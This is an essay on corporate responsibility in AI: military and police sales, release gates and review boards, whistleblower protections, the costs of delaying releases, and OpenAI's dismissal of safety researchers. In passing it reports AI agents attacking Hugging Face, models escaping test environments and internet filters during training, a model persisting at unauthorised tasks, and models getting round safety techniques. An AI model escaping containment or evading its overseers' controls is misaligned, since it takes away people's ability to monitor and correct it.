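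The pledge affected what Google sold, but its wording still allowed a lot of military work. For example, software that finds vehicles in drone footage doesn't have injury as its principal purpose, even if an officer uses the result to choose a target. Google also said from the start that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

In February 2025 Google removed the list of uses it would not pursue and instead promised human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Its leaders argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. That is a serious argument for doing some military work, but it does not explain why Google had to drop its ban on surveillance that violates international norms. An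 outsider could have checked a weapons contract against the old list, but it is much harder to show that a contract had too little due diligence.

### Facial recognition and the police

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies limited their sales of facial recognition within a week of each other. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon paused police use of its Rekognition service for one year. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights".

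IBM's promise depended heavily on the phrase "general-purpose". In 2023 journalists reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about £55 million to build the British government a biometrics system that would include face matching for the police. IBM replied that the system was not a general-purpose product and that it still opposed mass surveillance.

Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. But the pause covered only face comparison in criminal investigations, and in early 2024 a US government inventory showed that the FBI had begun a project using Rekognition to search images for items such as weapons. Microsoft had tied its refusal to the passage of a federal law. Congress did not pass one in the years that followed, and Microsoft kept the restriction. In 2024 it also barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

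Neither Amazon's limit nor Microsoft's covered every police force in the world, and none of the three companies promised to publish its exceptions. Microsoft's condition is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether Congress has passed a law, though people may disagree over whether that law is grounded in human rights.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft opened a review and announced on September 25 that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report. It cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, explaining that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It kept other contracts with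 Israel, including for cybersecurity.

A review Microsoft published earlier, in May, had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft acknowledged then that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. In the later review, it examined its own business records, such as bills and messages, but not the customer's stored data. Its ban on surveillance therefore had little effect until journalists found out what the customer was doing.

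The case also shows that a supplier can enforce its terms against a military customer after a sale. Microsoft could do this because it ran the services the unit relied on. If the same software had been on Israeli military servers, Microsoft could have withdrawn support and updates but probably not stopped the unit from using it. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the recordings within days of the first report and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

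### Who should decide military uses?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The principle behind the accusation deserves a proper answer because voters can remove a president but not the head of a technology company. Governments also have secret information that suppliers lack, and soldiers may die if a supplier changes its mind during an operation.

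This objection is strongest against permissions that a company grants or withholds case by case. A Pentagon official testified that in December 2025 Anthropic had offered exceptions to one of its limits, but only if the military called for approval in real time. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal, because an urgent military decision should not have to wait for an executive's approval. A supplier should settle any exceptions before the contract starts and have no power to reopen them during an operation.

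A limit that both sides know about before signing is different, because the government can reject it and buy elsewhere, build its own system or ask Congress for a law compelling companies to supply. A supplier that declines one kind of work doesn't stop the government from doing that work, as long as the government has alternatives. If only one company could make a vital product, its refusal would come close to the veto that Hegseth described. But Hegseth himself told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which weakens his complaint.

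Leaving everything to the law also assumes that legislators have considered the use in question. US agencies can buy Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant. An analyst might need days to turn such records into an account of one person's life, but a model could do it for millions of people. A practice may be lawful only because nobody could do it on that scale when Congress wrote the rules. And a company with customers in many countries can't simply defer to their governments, because some are unelected and some are enemies of each other.

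Anthropic's two limits rest on different kinds of authority. The company knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude was trained and where it fails, so it has good reason to refuse a use for which it considers Claude unreliable. It should also say what test results would change its mind. Its objection to mass surveillance is mainly a moral and legal judgement. It has no special expertise on those questions, but it doesn't need any to decline to take part.

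### If someone else will supply it

The other common objection is that refusing achieves nothing because a rival will take the contract. Several of these cases support it. Palantir took over work on Project Maven after Google left. Many US police forces bought facial recognition from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which kept selling it after the larger companies stopped. Constantin reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer said about 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models.

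That last figure also shows that replacing a supplier takes time, since the Pentagon had still not finished more than six months after the ban. It had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after designating it a risk, so it evidently did not regard all models as interchangeable. But the delay affected work that Anthropic had been willing to do, so outsiders cannot infer from it whether the military has since used another model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Such uses would probably be secret.

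The effect of a refusal depends heavily on how many other companies could supply the customer. If a company has two capable rivals and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing, its own refusal has a one-in-four chance of leaving the customer without a supplier. With nine rivals, the chance is about one in 500. Only a few companies make the most capable AI models, so their refusals matter more than those of the many companies that can build a face-matching tool. In practice, companies' choices are not independent. One refusal may encourage others, as seems to have happened with facial recognition in 2020, or a government may punish the first company that refuses to discourage the rest.

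In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams questioned whether only results matter. He imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and work faster. Williams argued that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, beyond their concern for the total amount of harm. The argument applies less clearly to a company than to a person, but it applies to the engineers who would have to build the product.

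Even someone who cares only about results should be wary of the claim that a rival will make the sale anyway. If all suppliers reason this way, they will all sell, although each might have preferred that nobody did. The claim is most persuasive when a named rival is ready to provide an equally good product immediately, and when staying involved gives the company real power to reduce the harm. A company that justifies a sale this way should be able to say what it will monitor, which uses it can stop and what would make it leave.

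## Who inside the company can stop a release

A company can release a product with a known serious fault because the people who found it had no power to stop the launch. A release gate is meant to prevent this by requiring a named person or body to approve the product before release.

### Designing a gate

The invented company's health chatbot falsely reassured 9% of the test users who asked about urgent symptoms in languages other than English. The company's release gate should apply to any change that calls for a new harm assessment, such as launching in a new country or switching to a new underlying model.

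The power to stop a release should also apply to trials on real users, however small, because a team in a hurry will otherwise call its launch a trial. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of their most capable models. In 2024, after an initial denial, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board reviewed it.

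The reviewers should look at the chatbot at the design stage, when changes are easy to make, and again before anyone announces a launch date. They should include a doctor and someone who knows the languages involved, and none of them should report to the head of the product.

Requiring more reviewers to object before a release stops means blocking fewer sound products but missing more serious faults. Suppose there are five reviewers judging independently, and each has a 70% chance of noticing a serious fault and a 10% chance of objecting to a sound product. If one objection is enough, the review catches 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, of serious faults, but it also stops 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of sound products. If three objections are needed, it stops fewer than 1% of sound products but catches only 84% of serious faults. A reasonable compromise is to let any one reviewer hold a release for two weeks while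 the product team answers in writing, and to require a majority to hold it for longer.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers judge independently. They won't if they all read the same summary, written by the team that wants to launch. They need the full test results, including failed runs and error rates for each language. Each should also write down a judgement before the group meets, so that junior members don't just agree with the most senior one. The company should keep these notes with the decision so it can check later whose warnings were right.

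Someone can usually overrule the reviewers. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. That is defensible, since a chief executive is accountable for the whole company. But an executive who overrules the reviewers should have to sign a written explanation, and the board of directors should receive that explanation and the reviewers' objections before the launch.

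A bonus for launching on time can undo these safeguards. Suppose a product manager will receive £20,000 if a product launches on time, and only she knows it has a fault. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone will find out she kept quiet, and she would lose the bonus if they did, keeping quiet is worth 0.9 × £20,000, or £18,000, on average. A further penalty would have to exceed £180,000 to outweigh that. Few companies could impose such a penalty, so it is much easier not to tie her bonus to the launch date.

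### Central boards, product teams and trusts

At Microsoft, product teams must report "sensitive uses" to a central office. These are systems that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. A central office can treat similar cases alike, and its staff don't depend on a product manager for promotion. But they know less about each product than the people building it, and they can become a bottleneck. Microsoft's office had received more than 900 cases by the end of 2023.

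Reviewers who work inside a product team learn about problems much sooner and can often fix them without a formal decision. But they share the team's deadlines and usually its boss, and the company can easily move them. In 2022 Microsoft transferred most of an ethics team that had worked closely with product designers, and in 2023 it laid off the remaining members while keeping its central responsible AI office.

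A board or trust above management has the most formal power but is the furthest from the product. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was designed to elect a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trust doesn't review releases. If the trustees thought a launch was reckless, their main remedy would be to choose different directors, who could then replace the chief executive. By then the product would have been on sale for months. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

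OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Fortune (2024) reported that three directors who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, lost their seats. The board had said that Altman was not consistently candid with it, so this was not a dispute over a single release. But it shows that a legal power may have little effect when employees and investors oppose its use.

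Directors can delay a release more easily than they can dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was a member, as were many other sitting directors, according to VentureBeat. In September OpenAI reorganised the committee without him and said the new committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Directors can use this power without a crisis, provided they hear about the concerns in time.

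The three arrangements work best together. Reviewers in the product team find problems early, a central board decides the serious cases, and directors see every case in which management overruled that board. A small company can't afford all of this, but it can give one person outside the product team the right to stop a launch.

### Ethics staff without authority

Companies employed people to work on responsible AI well before most gave them any power. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI workers at technology companies. Their colleagues were generally friendly, but problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if that meant getting in the way of a product launch.

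Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after they had trained a model, when major changes were hard to make. The staff couldn't order changes, so they relied on charm and persuasion. One staff member very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams "make a better product". Another spent his time working out which team members had the most influence, so that he could get them to attend when he presented his results.

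The companies rewarded growth in revenue or users, and the ethics staff had no comparable number to offer. When the staff recommended testing a model on different groups of people, engineers asked what score it had to reach, and the staff often had no answer. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the work depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

People who objected took a personal risk. A man who had started his company's ethics work left because he expected to find a fault just before a launch and "basically need to be the whistleblower", without any protection. Women and people from ethnic minorities often felt this risk more strongly.

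A few interviewees described a better process, in which their companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee had to approve any project the assessment classed as sensitive. Most of them liked it, partly because even a simple checklist could bring a project to the attention of experts.

The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements. One of the researchers worked at Google. The interviews also provide little evidence of how product managers saw ethics staff. Of six product managers who replied to the researchers' questions, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

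### What 161 studies found

More recent research suggests that the work has become more formal. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who build AI in industry, dating from 2019 to August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. Two team members annotated every paper, and the whole team sorted the findings into themes.

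In studies before 2023, responsible AI usually depended on individual enthusiasts. Developers found biases by accident or began informal checks after "water cooler conversations". Later studies describe dedicated jobs, regular fairness tests, internal audits and cross-departmental committees. Some companies now consider the quality of employees' documentation in performance reviews, which is one way to correct the incentives that Ali and colleagues described.

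Comparing early studies with later ones is a weak way to measure change because the researchers interviewed different people at different companies. One study avoids part of this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people in the field were taking AI ethics more seriously than before, but this is their impression rather than a record of what their companies did.

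The remaining gaps are large, and start-ups have the most difficulty with them. More than 120 of the papers report that practitioners lack expertise or training, and more than 120 report that companies give the work low priority. Many teams must fit their tests into schedules and budgets set by product managers, which leaves time only for superficial checks. More than 100 papers report that guidance is too general to use in daily work. For example, a team that runs a chatbot may need to judge whole conversations, but its fairness software was designed to check models that sort people into categories.

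These totals include papers from as early as 2019, so they don't show whether the problems are shrinking. They also count papers that mention a problem, not companies that have it.

The evidence has other limits. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, averaging 27 people each, and only two included controlled experiments. People may describe their own work generously, and interviews can't show whether a committee or a training course made any product safer. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. The review puts the share of studies that included Americans at about 80% in one place and 38% in another, but the sample is heavily Western either way.

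Five of the nine reviewers, including the first author, work at Microsoft Research, so a company that sells AI had a leading part in judging how well the industry does. All nine have also written papers that qualified for the review. They disclose both facts and do not flatter the industry, but an independent team might have chosen different themes. Most of the studies also predate generative AI or don't cover it, so their findings may not apply to laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where Deng and colleagues call for research.

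Newer evidence on the power to stop a release is not much more encouraging than the old. Deng and colleagues found that formal review boards were still relatively rare, and that existing boards often lacked clear authority, resources or a place in the development process. Companies have created more of the jobs that Ali and colleagues studied, but holding one of these jobs does not by itself give someone the power to delay a launch.

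### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo read, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to ABC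 News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They deny leaking a story about the company's models to the press and believe they acted within the scope of their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and that directors and senior executives knew about the work.

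Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked to have the access removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department didn't act. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what outsiders may see, since a company can't leave that decision to each employee. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which might help a rival or an attacker. But OpenAI has not identified the policies or the information, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The researchers naturally present their own conduct in the best light. Nobody outside the company has enough evidence to decide who is right.

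There is also no public evidence that the three were trying to stop a release. The case matters to release gates because remaining reviewers who can't tell permitted disagreement from misconduct will probably say less, whether or not the dismissals were justified. OpenAI could make them less afraid to speak up, without publishing anything confidential, by giving dismissed safety staff written reasons and having its board's safety committee review each case.

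OpenAI has already accepted part of the remedy in principle. The researchers asked it to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and the company said in the memo that it "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI publishes such rules.

### Whistleblowers and channels to outsiders

An internal release review does little to stop executives who ignore it. When that happens, staff need a way to raise concerns with someone those executives don't control, and protection if they do. That protection may help even if nobody comes forward, because an executive who overrules the reviewers knows that a regulator may one day read their objections.

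Companies usually start with an internal hotline. OpenAI said in June 2024 that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The value of a hotline depends on who answers it. In a letter to OpenAI, published by Senator Schatz's office, US senators asked who the company's reporting channels reported to. They also pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have policies against retaliation, and asked whether it followed the same rules.

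Even going directly to the board may be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, said HR gave him an official warning for sending directors a memo on weak security. OpenAI has said that his concerns did not lead to his later dismissal.

Contracts can stop people from speaking out after they leave. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it and tied these agreements to their shares, which were often worth a lot. After protests in 2024, it said it would release former employees from the agreements. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the company for this but warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

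Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the research group LawAI, who says that California law protects employees who report to the government, to the police or within their company, but not those who go to the press or to a private safety organisation. Bullock thinks it probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety organisations. On the known facts, the law would therefore probably not protect the three OpenAI researchers.

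In 2025, California also passed a law for developers of the most advanced models. It protects staff responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even when the company has broken no other law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. But the law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who reported that a health chatbot was injuring nine people a year in separate incidents would have to rely on other laws for protection.

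Bullock is right that an employee shouldn't be free to hand trade secrets to any group that calls itself a safety organisation. A company could instead name an outside body in advance, such as an evaluator bound by confidentiality, and promise in writing not to punish anyone who takes a safety concern to it. Deng and colleagues found researchers recommending external routes like this, but how to support them is still an open question.

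### Signs of a powerless gate

Several signs suggest that a gate exists mainly on paper. An employee can usually spot them, and a customer or investor can ask about them:

- The review begins after the company has announced a launch date or bought the advertising.
- The reviewers, or their manager, earn a bonus when products launch on time.
- The reviewers see the product team's summary but not the test results.
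- If the reviewers miss their deadline, the product goes ahead without them.
- The board approves products "with conditions", and nobody checks afterwards whether the team met them.
- Executives can overrule an objection without writing anything down.
- Reviewers who object tend to leave or move to other work, while the people who launched over their objections win promotion.
- Nobody can name a product that the gate changed, delayed or stopped.

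The last sign can mislead, because a good gate may stop very few products if teams fix faults before they submit anything. The company should therefore also record changes made during early reviews. But if a board has reviewed 200 products and changed none, then by the rule of three used for clean tests, the share it would change is probably below 1.5%. Either the company's teams are remarkably good, or the board is approving whatever it receives. An outsider could find out which by asking to see ten of the reviews, chosen at random, with the reviewers' original notes.

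## What slower releases and smaller markets cost

An effective release gate will sometimes stop a product that customers want to buy. The company then loses income while it fixes the fault, and some of those customers may never come back. Practising responsible AI means accepting part of that loss, so it helps to know how large the loss is and who bears it.

### Five kinds of cost

A product earns nothing until it goes on sale, and some customers will buy from a rival instead of waiting. The company also loses the business of any customers it turns away. Safeguards can make the product less attractive too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists Anthropic's data retention for its Fable models, which helps it detect misuse, among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. He also mentions unpopular models and strong competition from OpenAI, so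 outsiders can't tell how much of the slowdown came from data retention.

Safety work also takes staff and computing power. After its hacking incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). At a guessed $1 million a year each, those engineers cost $150 million a year, less than Anthropic's current daily revenue. The products they would have built are probably worth much more. Companies commit to paying for computing power years ahead, so it is expensive even when idle. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion.

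More rarely, a customer retaliates against a refusal by cancelling its other contracts. A government customer can also put pressure on the company's other customers.

### The price of a 30-day delay

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, or $185 million a day. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 5%. (That figure is invented, as are the others in this example apart from the revenue.) Holding the model back for 30 days then costs

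$17 billion ÷ 92 × 0.05 × 30 ≈ $277 million

If the company uses the 30 days to fix a fault that could cause a $10 billion incident, the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of that incident by about 2.8 percentage points ($277 million ÷ $10 billion), for example from 5% to 2.2%. If the chance was only 1%, eliminating it would save $100 million on average, enough to cover a delay of about 11 days.

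The $277 million is the loss if the company never recovers the month's extra revenue. That is about right for subscriptions, because a customer who starts a month late never pays for the missing month. But if customers wanted the model for one-off jobs, such as translating an archive, and ordered them a month later, the company would lose only a month's return on the money, or about $2.3 million at 10% a year.

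Losing customers to a rival is much more expensive. If a tenth of the new business went to rivals on one-year contracts, the company would lose that income for another 335 days, adding about $310 million. The delay would then cost $587 million and would have to lower the chance of the incident by 5.9 percentage points to break even. An executive estimating the cost of a delay should therefore ask first how many customers would sign long contracts elsewhere, and then how many days the delay will last.

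Lost revenue also overstates the cost of a delay, because some of that revenue would have gone on computing and other costs of serving customers. If those took half, the original 30-day delay would cost about $139 million and break even if it lowered the chance of an incident by 1.4 percentage points. A delay reduces risk only if the company uses the time for something useful, such as testing or repairs.

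### Harm that other people pay for

The calculation also assumes that the company would bear the whole $10 billion. In practice, much of the harm would fall on outsiders, such as a hospital whose computers stop working and its patients. If the company expected to pay only $1 billion, through lawsuits and lost business, the delay would have to lower the chance of the incident by almost 28 percentage points to be worth it financially. A company that counted only its own losses would release the model, even though waiting would be better for society. This is the main reason responsible practice can't rest on self-interest alone.

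Insurance might narrow the gap, since an insurer would charge a careless company more. But Anthropic warns investors in its share-offering documents that a catastrophic incident could cost more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, could cover (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticises the filing for describing harms only as potential costs to Anthropic. He keeps a register of 103 AI risks that records who has been harmed. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic content. Both cases involve other organisations' systems, so they don't show what harm Anthropic's products have done. But he also proposes that Anthropic publish a second statement,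 on risks to the public, which would supply a number that the delay calculation needs and that shareholders have little reason to ask for.

Delaying a release may deprive people of benefits, such as a diagnosis that a doctor would have found with the new model. The patient loses little if a rival's model would have served her just as well. But if nothing else would have, the company should count her loss as carefully as it counts the harm from releasing too early.

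### Business lost after the Pentagon's designation

The best-documented costs of a refusal are those Anthropic described in its lawsuit over its designation as a supply chain risk. Three executives gave sworn statements to the court in March 2026, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, estimated that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". He thought Anthropic could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other firms that depend on the Pentagon. The head of its public sector business predicted that it would immediately lose more than $150 million a year from existing and expected defence contracts.

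The commercial losses executives itemised were much smaller than Rao's total. A partner switched to a rival's model for work at the US Food and Drug Administration, eliminating more than $100 million of expected revenue, and a financial technology company cut a $10 million contract to $5 million. About $105 million was clearly lost in these two cases. Another $195 million or so was in disrupted negotiations and a contract that a customer had paused, and some of it might have come back. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*, a drug company also asked to shorten its contract by ten months.

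Anthropic kept growing quickly. In early March its revenue was running at more than $19 billion a year, according to Cryptopolitan's *Anthropic shakes off Pentagon beef* (2026). The third-quarter figure works out to $68 billion a year, more than three times as much.

Rao's forecast has been neither confirmed nor refuted. He had a motive to choose a high estimate, because the company was asking a judge for urgent help. But his forecast assumed that the government's actions would stand, and a judge suspended many of them within three weeks. Growth also can't show what revenue would have been without the dispute. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it would otherwise have earned $18 billion.

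The statements do show that losses from retaliation can far exceed the value of the contract itself, which in this dispute was up to $200 million. A company that weighs only the contract's value against its principles will underestimate how much it could lose by refusing a government customer.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic devotes about 94 pages of its roughly 300-page prospectus to risks. Nolan reports that the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI and says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques. The company also tells investors that the Pentagon dispute could seriously damage its reputation however the courts rule, and lead customers to delay or abandon purchases.

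Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. He reads Anthropic as saying that it will not slow down on its own and will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Investors who take this literally should expect the company to hold back particular releases but keep competing.

A company can be sued over what it tells investors, which discourages it from hiding risks in a prospectus. *The State of AI*, a newsletter, therefore argues that a prospectus deserves more trust than Anthropic's earlier warnings of existential risk, which it says were easy to make and helped distinguish the company from competitors. But liability also encourages a company to list every risk it can think of, since investors can hardly complain later about a danger it disclosed, so a long list of risks is poor evidence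 that the company will pay to reduce them.

Shareholders could object if Anthropic accepted these costs. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic must balance their interests against its public purpose. They would have little power to change this, because a company controlled by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That protects leaders whether or not they want to accept a costly delay.

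### Models held back from 2019 to 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing fears that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates had built and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI lost little by waiting, because it had no product to sell, and it used the time to study misuse with outside researchers. But the lack of strong evidence of misuse doesn't show whether the delay was needed, because the model might have been harmless anyway.

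Google and Anthropic later lost more by holding back chatbots. Google demonstrated a capable one, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not offer it to the general public, partly because it worried about false and offensive answers. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it, partly to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became the company most people associated with chatbots. When Google hurried to introduce a rival in February 2023, an error in its advertising contributed to a one-day fall of about $100 billion in its parent company's market value.

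Both companies recovered and now sell some of the best models in the world. Much of the business they gave up was therefore only postponed, though OpenAI still has the best-known product. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, since a chatbot threatened the search engine that earned most of its money.

The largest recent pauses were OpenAI's. Heath (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused its most advanced training after a model escaped a test environment, and had moved resources to safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also attributed the pause to early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. It had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11.

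On September 20 another agent escaped. While looking up information during training, it used a gap in its internet filters to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. The company then paused training and testing of its newest models and said it would never resume that training run, even though the training already penalised such escapes. OpenAI lost the computing that had gone into the run, but ChatGPT and the service for business customers stayed on sale, so its existing income was safe.

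Three days after announcing the second pause, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which is useful to customers but harmful when it persists in doing something nobody authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

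Governments impose some delays, and a company deserves no credit for those. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by mid-July, the US government had intervened twice in five weeks to restrict or delay access to advanced models.

### When a cost is evidence of commitment

Customers, regulators and job applicants want to know which companies are serious about safety, but every company says it is. A costly signal can help them tell. The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973, using education as his example. If a degree is easier for able people to earn, employers can learn something about a graduate's ability from it, even if the course teaches nothing useful.

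For a company, the condition is

cost to a committed company < value of the trust it earns < cost to an uncommitted company

Suppose a company is considering whether to let outside evaluators publish whatever they find. A careful company expects them to find few problems, so publication would cost it $20 million. A careless company has more to hide and would lose $300 million in sales. If the resulting trust is worth $100 million, the careful company would gain $80 million by inviting the evaluators, while the careless one would lose $200 million. Only the careful company would invite them, so outsiders can infer from the invitation that the company is careful.

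A 30-day delay is less informative. Suppose it costs a committed company and an uncommitted one $277 million each. If the trust gained is worth $400 million, both will delay, and if it is worth $200 million, neither will delay for the sake of trust. The delay doesn't distinguish them in either case, however much money is at stake. To do so, an act must cost the uncommitted company more, either because it exposes something that company would rather hide or because it rules out something that company wants to do later.

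Restraint can also be good marketing. By withholding GPT-2, OpenAI signaled that it had built something powerful. A reputation for caution also helps with recruitment. It drew Jacob Coxon to Anthropic, although Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that he was leaving. The trust a company earns may be worth more than the delay costs, which would make the delay an ordinary investment.

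A company can benefit from pausing training even when the pause is genuine. When OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed a pause with staff in September, the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Pausing training could free chips for paying customers. This doesn't prove that the shortage influenced the later pause, which followed a specific incident. It is also hard to explain postponing GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of the company's annual developer conference as publicity. But OpenAI hasn't quantified what it called the "real competitive cost" of pausing, so outsiders can't check how much it gave up.

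Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms fits the condition better. Officials had told the company what they would do to it if it refused, and a supplier that didn't care about the two disputed limits could have avoided those consequences by signing. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic cared about those limits. It is much weaker evidence of how the company will act on other subjects, and two days earlier Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally.

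### Whether responsible practice pays

Much of the research that finds a business case for responsible AI comes from companies that sell AI products or advice. Google sponsored a 2020 report by the Economist Intelligence Unit that argued for one. Microsoft, which sells responsible AI tools, commissioned a 2024 survey from the research firm IDC, in which more than three-quarters of those using such tools said the tools had helped in areas such as privacy, customer experience and reputation. MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on responsible AI, found in 2022 that firms with mature programmes were much more likely than others to report business benefits.

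The funding is a reason for caution, but the method is a bigger problem. These surveys mostly rely on managers' judgments of whether their own programmes work. Prosperous, well-run companies can also afford larger programmes, so responsibility and profit may be linked even if responsibility doesn't raise profit. A better study would compare similar companies before and after an outside event forced some of them to change, and would measure sales instead of relying on managers' opinions.

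Individual disasters give firmer evidence of what carelessness can cost. In October 2023 a self-driving taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open with regulators about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, having spent more than $10 billion on it. The accident does not account for all of that loss, since the business was already losing money, but concealing the dragging badly damaged trust in the company.

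The Cruise case was also picked with hindsight, and careless companies that went unpunished are harder to find. Cruise suffered because a regulator had the power to take its cars off the road. Where nobody has that power, a company may profit from harm that others bear. Responsible practice is probably profitable when customers can see the difference and someone can penalise failure, and often isn't when neither is true.

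### The competition argument

The usual objection to holding back alone is that it hands the market, and perhaps control of the technology, to less careful rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported wide agreement that AI development might need to slow down, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced.

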